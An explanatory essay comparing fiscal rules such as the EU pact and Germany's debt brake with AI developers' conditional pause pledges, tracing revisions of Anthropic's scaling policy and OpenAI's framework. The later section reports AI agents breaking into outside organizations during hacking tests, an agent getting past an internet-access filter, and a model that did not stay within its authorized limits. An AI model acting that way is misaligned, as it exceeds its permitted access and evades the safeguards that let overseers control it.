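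Seven countries had fiscal rules in 1990, and 92 did by 2015. Of the 89 that limited deficits or debt, 55 had a formal enforcement procedure. In the European Union, the Stability and Growth Pact limits deficits to 3% of GDP and debt to 60%. A country that exceeds these limits may have to follow a schedule of corrections and could eventually face sanctions. A national rule may instead rely on courts, automatic spending cuts or a fiscal council, an independent body that checks the government's forecasts.

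Lenders can also punish a government that breaks the rules by charging it higher interest rates. Halac and Yared cite an estimate that EU countries that break the rules pay 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more than those that comply, though lenders may be reacting to weak public finances rather than to the breach itself.

Governments keep to fiscal limits only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Halac and Yared cite. They break these limits more often when legal and political institutions are weak, when the limits are strict, and after bad economic news.

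The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker*, maintained by the secretariat of its advisory European Fiscal Board, compares EU countries' finances with the main numerical limits in the Stability and Growth Pact. On average, countries have complied in just over half of cases since 1998, with large and lasting differences between them. The tracker doesn't account for the pact's many exceptions, so some of the breaches it counts were legal.

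A compliance rate doesn't measure how much a rule changes behaviour. A government may meet its limit because the economy is booming, or miss it and still borrow less than it would have without a rule.

### Do the rules change what governments do?

Countries with fiscal rules tend to have smaller deficits, but voters who dislike debt may be responsible for both the rules and the smaller deficits. Some governments may also adopt rules when their finances are already improving and the limits look easy to meet. Others adopt them after a large deficit, which might have shrunk anyway.

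Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018) combined the results of 30 studies in *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* and found that rules appeared to restrain governments. But studies that didn't account for governments choosing whether to adopt a rule gave biased results, and there was also evidence of publication bias. In the 2016 version of the paper, Heinemann and colleagues reported that journal articles were more likely than working papers to contain significant effects. Correcting for either bias made the effects too uncertain to be statistically significant. Fiscal rules may still restrain governments, but these biases make simple comparisons much less convincing.

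Potrafke is more optimistic, and concludes that rules reduce deficits, spending and borrowing costs. He acknowledges that many of the national studies show only correlations. A German employers' campaign group helped fund his survey. In *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules*, Lehtimäki and Kraemer (2026) also find that the EU's pact improved average budget balances. Kraemer works for the European Commission, which oversees the pact.

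The best evidence in Potrafke's survey comes from Italian towns. In 1999, Italy's central government imposed fiscal rules on all of them, and in 2001 it relaxed the rules for those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Veronica Grembi and her co-authors compared towns just below that size with towns just above it, before and after the change. In the towns with relaxed rules, deficits rose by around 30% over four years and taxes fell.

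The towns had not chosen their own rules, so their voters' attitudes to debt can't explain the difference. But for the same reason, the study provides little evidence about rules that a national government imposes on itself. The Italian government could punish a town that broke the rules, but nobody has the same power over a national government.

### France and Germany in 2003

The EU tried to enforce its fiscal rules by having governments police each other under the Stability and Growth Pact. Germany had pressed for the pact in the 1990s to restrain countries it thought less disciplined. But in 2002, Germany and France both ran deficits above the pact's limit of 3% of GDP, and they did so again in 2003.

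In November 2003, the European Commission recommended taking the last formal step before sanctions. The decision belonged to the member states' finance ministers, but too few of them voted for the step, and they put the procedure on hold instead. In 2004, the European Court of Justice ruled that the ministers could not suspend the procedure in that way but had been free not to adopt the Commission's recommendation. In 2005, governments loosened the pact by allowing more reasons for exceeding the limit and more time to correct a breach.

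A minister who votes to punish France may later need France's vote. After the euro crisis, the EU therefore changed the procedure so that some sanctions would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against them. This gave the Commission more power, but the Commission was lenient too. When Spain and Portugal failed to correct their deficits in 2016, it recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

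A weakly enforced fiscal rule may be worse than no rule. Potrafke describes a model by Alessandro Dovis and Rishabh Kirpalani in which local governments are unsure whether the central government will punish excessive borrowing. In the model, a rule forces a central government that won't punish them to reveal this earlier, and local governments then borrow more than they would have without the rule.

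The EU replaced much of the system in 2024. Each country now agrees to a path for its spending over several years. In July 2024, ministers opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France. They later gave France until 2029 to bring its deficit below 3% of GDP.

The EU's new fiscal rules started badly. The Commission relaxed its supervision during the changeover, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* (2025). By March 2026, the European Fiscal Board was criticizing the Commission for applying the rules too mechanically, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against "mechanical" application of Stability and Growth Pact*. In a survey by EU IFIs, a network of national fiscal watchdogs, just over a quarter of respondents thought their country was likely to comply fully with its 2026 spending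 target.

### Germany's debt brake

In 2009, Germany put a stricter limit in its constitution. The *debt brake* took full effect for the federal government in 2016 and limits its deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, but changing the rule requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The rule seems to have restrained Germany. Its public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, though steady growth and very low interest rates helped. Germany's constitutional court also enforced the limit more strictly than EU ministers had theirs. In November 2023, the court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The resulting budget shortfall helped break up the governing coalition a year later.

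Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats promised in their manifesto to keep Germany's debt brake, and won the February 2025 election. In March, before he took office, they joined the Social Democrats and Greens to loosen it. Defence spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the borrowing limit, and a separate fund can borrow €500 billion for infrastructure over 12 years. The three parties passed the change in the outgoing parliament because they would not have had the required two-thirds of the seats in the new one.

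The budget for 2026 planned about €180 billion of new federal borrowing, including special funds. The original limit of 0.35% of GDP would have been about €16 billion, before adjusting for the state of the economy.

Part of this change may not have been time-inconsistent. If the legislators of 2009 had known that Russia would invade Ukraine and that Europe would come to doubt American protection, many might have wanted an exception for defence. This argument is weaker for infrastructure, because anyone could have predicted in 2009 that bridges would need repair. Critics of the debt brake reply that it discouraged useful investment and was a bad rule from the start. Potrafke finds no sign that fiscal rules generally reduce public investment, though Germany could be an exception.

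### The EU's exception for defence

Germany's defence borrowing also had to fit the EU's rules. In March 2025, the Commission invited countries to use their *national escape clauses*, which let a government depart from its agreed spending path in exceptional circumstances. Those that did could spend up to an extra 1.5% of GDP on defence each year from 2025 to 2028. By October 2025, ministers had approved this for 16 countries, including Germany.

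This exception has a cap, an end date and an outside body that must approve it, all features that the history of the gold standard supports. It will probably be hard to end, because soldiers' salaries and the upkeep of new weapons will continue after 2028, and NATO's members have promised to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035. In the survey by EU IFIs, 90% of the watchdogs saw defence spending as an important risk, particularly as the escape clauses expire.

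### Meeting the number and missing the point

A government can also obey a fiscal rule without borrowing any less. Suppose its deficit is already at the limit of €3 billion and it wants to give its loss-making railway another €2 billion. A subsidy would raise the deficit to €5 billion, but if the government can record the payment as a purchase of shares in the railway, the official deficit stays at €3 billion because the government has exchanged money for an asset. Its debt still rises by €5 billion, and the shares may be worth nothing.

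Economists call the gap between the deficit and the rise in debt a *stock-flow adjustment*. It often has legitimate causes, such as a change in the value of debt in foreign currency. But Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in 2006 that EU governments had used these adjustments to make their deficits look smaller once the pact's limits applied. They did so especially for the part of the deficit caused by a weak economy, when cutting spending or raising taxes would have been most painful. Such *creative accounting* is easier to detect when a rule limits debt as well as deficits.

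Other methods leave less evidence. A government that faces a limit on spending can give an industry a tax break instead of a subsidy. *On the unintended consequence of fiscal rules* says tax breaks suit this purpose because they are harder to see, although they would still count against a limit on deficits. A government can also promise higher pensions, which cost nothing until people retire. Potrafke cites a model in which tighter rules on borrowing lead to more such promises.

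More rules don't always help. Gordo notes in *The Implementation of the Revamped European Fiscal Rules* that some governments took advantage of differences between national and EU rules, which made both harder to enforce.

Germany's special funds are more open than this. In 2022, parliament changed the constitution to create a €100 billion fund for the armed forces, and everyone could see how much it would borrow. But the 2025 infrastructure fund is meant for additional investment, and nobody can observe what the government would have invested without it. If the government moves a planned bridge from the ordinary budget to the fund, it can spend the freed money on something else. Potrafke thinks creative accounting needs much more research, partly because nobody has compiled international data on supplementary budgets.

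### When the only punishment is more of the same

Even if a government isn't fined for breaking a fiscal rule, it may fear that doing so will lead its successors to break the rule too. Chile broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and according to Halac and Yared, the next government continued to ignore it. This punishment hurts the whole country as well as the government that broke the rule. Halac and Yared ask which rule is best when no other punishment is available and only the government knows how much it needs to borrow.

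Suppose the best deficit is 1% of GDP in a normal year and 3% in a bad one, but the government always wants to run a deficit two percentage points higher. One year in ten is bad, and outsiders can't tell which years those are. The loss is the square of the difference between the actual deficit and the best one, plus any penalty.

| Rule | Deficit in a normal year | Deficit in a bad year | Average loss |
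|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 4.0 |
| Limit of 2.8%, penalty of 5 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.9 |
| Limit of 1%, penalty of 5 | 1% | 5% | 0.9 |
| Limit of 1.2%, penalty of 15 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.4 |

With a penalty of 5, society can have either a loose limit that the government always keeps or a tight one that it breaks in every bad year. The tight limit is better, even though the country suffers the penalty each time the government breaks it. If more than about one year in four were bad, the country would suffer the penalty too often and the loose limit would be better. With a penalty of 15, society could have a fairly tight limit that the government never breaks.

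Halac and Yared similarly prove that, in a wide range of economies, the best rule leads to some breaches only if the available penalties are weak and the shocks that cause breaches are fairly rare. A compliance rate below 100% therefore does not prove that a rule has failed. But a rate near 50% is hard to defend this way, because a limit that governments break so often should probably be looser.

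Halac and Yared (2025), in *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, study how such a punishment could arise without anyone designing it. In their model, a country alternates between responsible and irresponsible regimes. Each government in the responsible regime limits its spending because it fears starting a period of irresponsibility. In the irresponsible regime, governments overspend until they cause a crisis that restores discipline. The country moves between regimes only when its need to borrow is unusually large.

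Fear of undisciplined successors can keep a government to a fiscal rule only if governments are strongly biased towards deficits. If the bias were slight, successors would behave nearly as well without discipline as with it, so the government would have little to fear. Jensen's central bank contracts weakened reputation for the same reason.

The EU's history loosely resembles this cycle. Governments broke the pact in 2003 and loosened it in 2005, then tightened it after the debt crisis that began in Greece. But the Greek crisis also had causes outside the model, including false budget figures. In 2009, Greece raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%.

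### Why have monetary promises held up better?

Inflation in most rich countries stayed close to target for about two decades before 2021, while many of the same countries repeatedly broke their fiscal limits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because central banks also miss their targets and face no strict annual limit. Wars and pandemics also put more pressure on budgets than on interest rates.

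But a government gives up more by keeping a fiscal rule than by handing over control of interest rates. Without that control it loses the power to create surprise inflation, which it could rarely use anyway. Deficits pay for pensions and tax cuts before an election even when everyone expects them, so a government that keeps a fiscal rule gives up something it wants, and much of the benefit goes to its successors.

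The punishment for inflation also comes sooner than for debt. Workers can ask for higher wages at their next negotiation, while a country can often add to its debt for years before lenders object. Inflation is harder to hide than borrowing because people see prices every week, but few check stock-flow adjustments.

Delegation accounts for some of the difference as well. A central bank can change interest rates without asking parliament, but few voters would let unelected officials decide who pays more tax or whose pension to cut. Fiscal councils therefore mostly give advice. Fiscal rules have had more effect where an outside body has real power over borrowing, as Italy's national government had over towns and the constitutional court had over Germany's budget.

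The two kinds of promise also depend on each other. A government that breaks a fiscal rule and adds to its debt has more reason to pressure its central bank.

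## What did AI developers promise, and what did they do?

Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI have published limits on their own behaviour. Most are *conditional pledges*, in which a company promises that, if a certain condition is met, it will stop training or releasing models until it has suitable safeguards. The condition is usually a test result showing that a new model could do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon.

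Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had followed by early 2026.

### Anthropic's first promise

Anthropic (2023) modelled its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each higher level required stronger measures against misuse and theft of the model.

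Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A model can become dangerous in the middle of training, so the tests had to give early warning. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It wanted each test to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it planned to test again after every fourfold increase. If the danger begins at 600 units, the test triggers at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but would be tested again at 396, before reaching 600.

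If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk. It could resume once the safeguards were ready, or sooner if the test proved too cautious and the company had written new tests and updated the policy. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

The policy had one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency, and Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Before loosening its rules, Anthropic would consult governments, and it would explain its reasons in public as far as it could.

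In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

But Anthropic's board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. That made the policy much easier to change than Germany's debt brake, although Anthropic had to publish the new text before acting on it.

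### The Seoul commitments and other frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk before a summit in France in early 2025. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models.

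The wording is strong, but each company sets its own threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether its models have crossed it. This is like a fiscal rule that lets each finance minister choose the deficit limit and measure the deficit.

Two large developers then made their promises depend partly on what their rivals did. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends its safeguards for the whole industry and warns that the company's own use of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

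OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in areas such as hacking or biology. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

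### A wider exception

Anthropic had already written an exception of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, was still a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. If a model needed level 3 protection that was not ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete it if the problem was security. It would also pause training any equally or more capable model until the required security was in place.

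In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower these requirements if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic had rejected much the same reasoning in the 2023 footnote.

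Anthropic also loosened its testing requirements in the new version. It would run full tests after six months of improvements to a model, rather than three, and it dropped the sixfold safety margin.

At the same time, the company published a list of its own lapses, which remains in its history of the policy (Anthropic 2026). Its latest tests had been three days late. Some had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The lapses look minor, and few companies would have volunteered them. Still, Anthropic responded to two of them by relaxing the requirements it had missed.

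### The promise to define level 4

A more serious dispute arose in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need level 3 protection. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define level 4, including the tests that would give warning of it, before training a level 3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not done so.

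An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require level 4. Obsolete answered that the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests.

The policy's changelog supports part of each account. It records that Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in neat levels. The company therefore did not break the policy in force when it released the model, but it had removed the promise less than two months earlier, when it must have been close to needing the definition.

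On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said the main danger was large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft. That may well be right, but no outsider had to agree before the change took effect.

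The version from that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic's main reason was that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone.

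The table compares what the three main versions of Anthropic's policy require if the company is about to build a dangerous model and its safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | 2023 | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals | Pause | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until its own are as good |
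| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause | May lower its requirements | No duty to delay |
| A reckless rogue state is about to cause a catastrophe | May loosen its rules | May lower its requirements | No duty to delay |

The duties in the last column apply only to models that could make AI progress about twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024. They also depend on Anthropic having clear or strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which it admits it will often lack, so the third row is likely to be the usual case.

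Some promises remained unconditional. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as level 3 against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It will also keep an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its procedures. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. But the company had planned security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state for more capable models, and that became only a recommendation for the industry.

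Version 3.0 added two kinds of publication. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, though it says they are "not hard commitments". In *Risk Reports*, published every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This rule is stricter than the 2024 policy, under which Anthropic only had to consult the Trust before lowering its requirements.

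An outside expert has to review a Risk Report only if it covers a model above the high threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund say that otherwise the company will be "grading its own homework".

Anthropic changed one threshold at a convenient time. Under the previous policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with the much higher one about doubling the speed of progress, and dropped the promise to make the case. In Anthropic's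 defence, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to reach the threshold, and Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

Many people had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, and some lost trust in the company when it dropped the promise. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it. Their own first reaction to the change was also negative. They became more favourable on closer reading, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because they preferred an honest statement to a promise Anthropic would not keep.

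They also point out that the 2024 footnote had already made the promise conditional, so version 3.0 did not abolish an absolute commitment. But the earlier policy required Anthropic to stop unless it invoked the exception and admitted how dangerous the situation was, while version 3.0 lets it continue unless one of the listed situations arises. A Risk Report that calls the danger high and then defends going ahead would also attract less attention than a pause, as Williams and Freund acknowledge.

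Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had also accepted. The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold has no exception for what rivals are doing. Anthropic could reconcile the two by defining intolerable risk in terms of the risk its models add to that from other developers' models, but this would make the Seoul promise much weaker than it sounds.

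Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not restore the duty to pause. In April 2026, version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which Anthropic described as a clarification. Any company has that freedom, so stating it commits Anthropic to nothing. By July, version 3.4 said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy does not list.

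Other revisions changed who could check Anthropic. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to show complete reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. It gave its growth and the need to protect sensitive information as reasons.

### OpenAI's pauses

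Developers did pause some work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

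The research group METR investigated how the agents had behaved during the attack. That gave outsiders an independent account of the accident, but they seem to have had only OpenAI's word about the pause.

This pause followed an accident, whereas the Preparedness Framework bases its requirements on what a model can do. Another step that month came closer to fulfilling the earlier pledge. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during development at that level.

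A broader pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, which covers work where a model operates other software. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to a series of incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date. It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that OpenAI itself judges.

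A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a highly capable model, so it could be read as requiring this decision, but it leaves OpenAI to judge what is adequate. Outsiders could see that the model was not released in October, but they could not repeat the tests.

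### Anthropic's pauses

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks). None of the cases listed in version 3.4 requires a halt after an accident, so this pause appears to have been voluntary.

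On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company would begin pre-training its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and would wait longer if work on safety and security had not progressed enough. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei called the decision precautionary and said no specific incident had prompted it, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

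Anthropic postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which relays a report by Anadolu. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones.

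The first version of Anthropic's policy might have required a delay like this if the model was likely to become dangerous before the safeguards were ready, but the current version probably did not. It requires a delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead, but Amodei argued that six weeks mattered because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. It also requires a delay when all close rivals have strong safeguards, which would be hard to claim after OpenAI's agents broke into another company that summer.

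Anthropic therefore stopped although no promise required it to, nine months after saying it could not promise to stop alone. The delay shows that a developer may accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety even when its rivals are close. The size of that disadvantage depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. It is continuing research and development on a smaller scale, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the new model would have been ready to train in November.

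## Why were the pledges to pause weakened?

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and dropped the promise in February 2026 without having paused under it. Time inconsistency is one possible explanation. A promise to pause can help a developer gain trust, attract staff or get lighter regulation as soon as people believe it. When the time comes to pause, the developer already has those benefits and faces only the disadvantages of pausing.

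The change could also come from a *collective action problem*, in which all would gain if everyone held back, but each does worse by holding back alone. If a lone pause never helped anyone, Anthropic should have promised from the start to pause only if its rivals did. Or the company may have learned something after 2023, for example that the safeguards were infeasible or that the risks were different from what it had thought.

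| Explanation | Would Anthropic have been wise to bind itself in 2023? | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Yes | The pledge brought early benefits, and Anthropic weakened it as the cost came closer, although no important fact had changed |
| Collective action | Only if its rivals were bound too | Anthropic stops when its rivals stop, and works to get everyone bound |
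| New information | It seemed so then, but not in hindsight | Anthropic learned things it could not have known in 2023, and some of them made it stricter |

### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. He has defended it at length, for reasons that overlap with the company's official ones but sometimes go further.

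Both assume that a lone pause may not make the world safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer and a careless one both go ahead, and 2% if both pause. Anthropic fears that if only the careful one pauses, the chance could rise to, say, 11%, because the careless one would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. If the chance fell to 8% instead, a lone pause would help, and a company that refused to pause would mainly be protecting its business. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

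Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen, though it considers that situation likely enough to prepare for.

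Critics reply that a developer is careful only if it acts carefully, so one that moves as fast as a careless rival is no longer careful. This is a good objection to racing without safeguards, but a weaker one to Anthropic's actual policy, under which it kept its existing safeguards.

Karnofsky doubts that the race is a collective action problem. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as a chance to overtake. If they would not want even a pause that everyone joined, an offer to pause together would not persuade them, and only a government could make them stop. The official policy, however, attributes the change to a collective action problem.

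Another premise is that tests cannot show clearly when a model has become dangerous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

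Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but uncertain evidence persuades few people. Critics answer that Anthropic wrote the vague thresholds itself, while its defenders point out that nobody seems to have proposed better ones at the time. Ambiguity is a reason to expect less help from others, but it does not by itself make a pause less useful, and the 2023 policy already had a safety margin.

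Anthropic also argues that it could not meet the later requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have strong enough security by then without pausing, possibly for years.

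The difficulty of the safeguards was largely foreseen. Anthropic says it recognized from the start that some of the later ones would probably be difficult or impossible for one company, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. Karnofsky also recalls doubting in 2023 that a company could keep its models safe from hostile states if AI advanced very quickly. A pledge to pause is meant for when safeguards are not ready, so their difficulty is a strange reason to drop it unless the pause itself would do harm.

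The outlook for government help did change. Anthropic says that policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety made little headway with the US federal government. Critics complain that the company treats political will as beyond its control, although a leading developer can influence it. They argue that a sacrifice such as a pause might have changed minds. Karnofsky thinks that pausing alone under those conditions would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and hire staff. He also thinks a proposal to call off a race is more credible when it comes from someone who is winning.

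Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but conclude that Anthropic should have responded by pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic did more of this later in 2026. In June it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that a pause would need all the leading developers to take part and a credible way for them to show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

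Karnofsky's last argument is that rigid promises about an unpredictable technology often turn out to require the wrong thing. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic has met at least one of these early. It had until January 2027 to build a system that could get past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try, and it finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic judged its own success, but this is some evidence that a public goal can lead a company to do safety work without a threat to stop training. We still don't know what Anthropic would do if the work were unfinished at the deadline.

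### How much would a broken pledge cost?

The pledge may have benefited Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the company's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice it was known for, though he does not single out the promise to pause. Critics report that employees described the policy to them as binding, and that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific examples.

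It is harder to show that the pledge led to lighter regulation. Williams and Freund note that policies like Anthropic's became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers might have been stricter if companies had promised less, but the political climate that Anthropic describes could have kept the rules light anyway.

The policy also helped inside the company. Anthropic says it made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching new models, which led to better filters against weapons-related requests. A threat to stop training can make engineers finish safeguards sooner, but if they still fail, stopping training cannot change how hard they worked.

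Fear of losing trust could still keep a developer to its promise, as it can keep a central bank from inflating. The following example is the writer's own illustration, with made-up numbers. A pause costs the developer 10. Breaking the pledge costs it 2 a quarter in lost trust, starting next quarter, and its discount factor is 0.9 a quarter. Over an unlimited future, the lost trust adds up to

2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18

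This is more than 10, so the developer keeps its pledge. But suppose it thinks that the race to build the most powerful AI will be decided within four quarters, and that trust will be worth nothing to it after that. The loss is then only

2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 6.2

and the developer breaks the pledge.

| When the developer expects the race to end | Loss from breaking the pledge | If the pause costs 10 | If the pause costs 5 |
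|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| After 8 quarters | 10.3 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| After 4 quarters | 6.2 | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| After 2 quarters | 3.4 | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| 10% chance of ending each quarter | 8.5 | Breaks it | Keeps it |

A developer that expects very fast progress therefore has the least to fear from losing people's trust, even though a pause might matter most when progress is fast. Pausing probably also puts a developer at a greater disadvantage in a short race, because the developer has less time to catch up afterwards.

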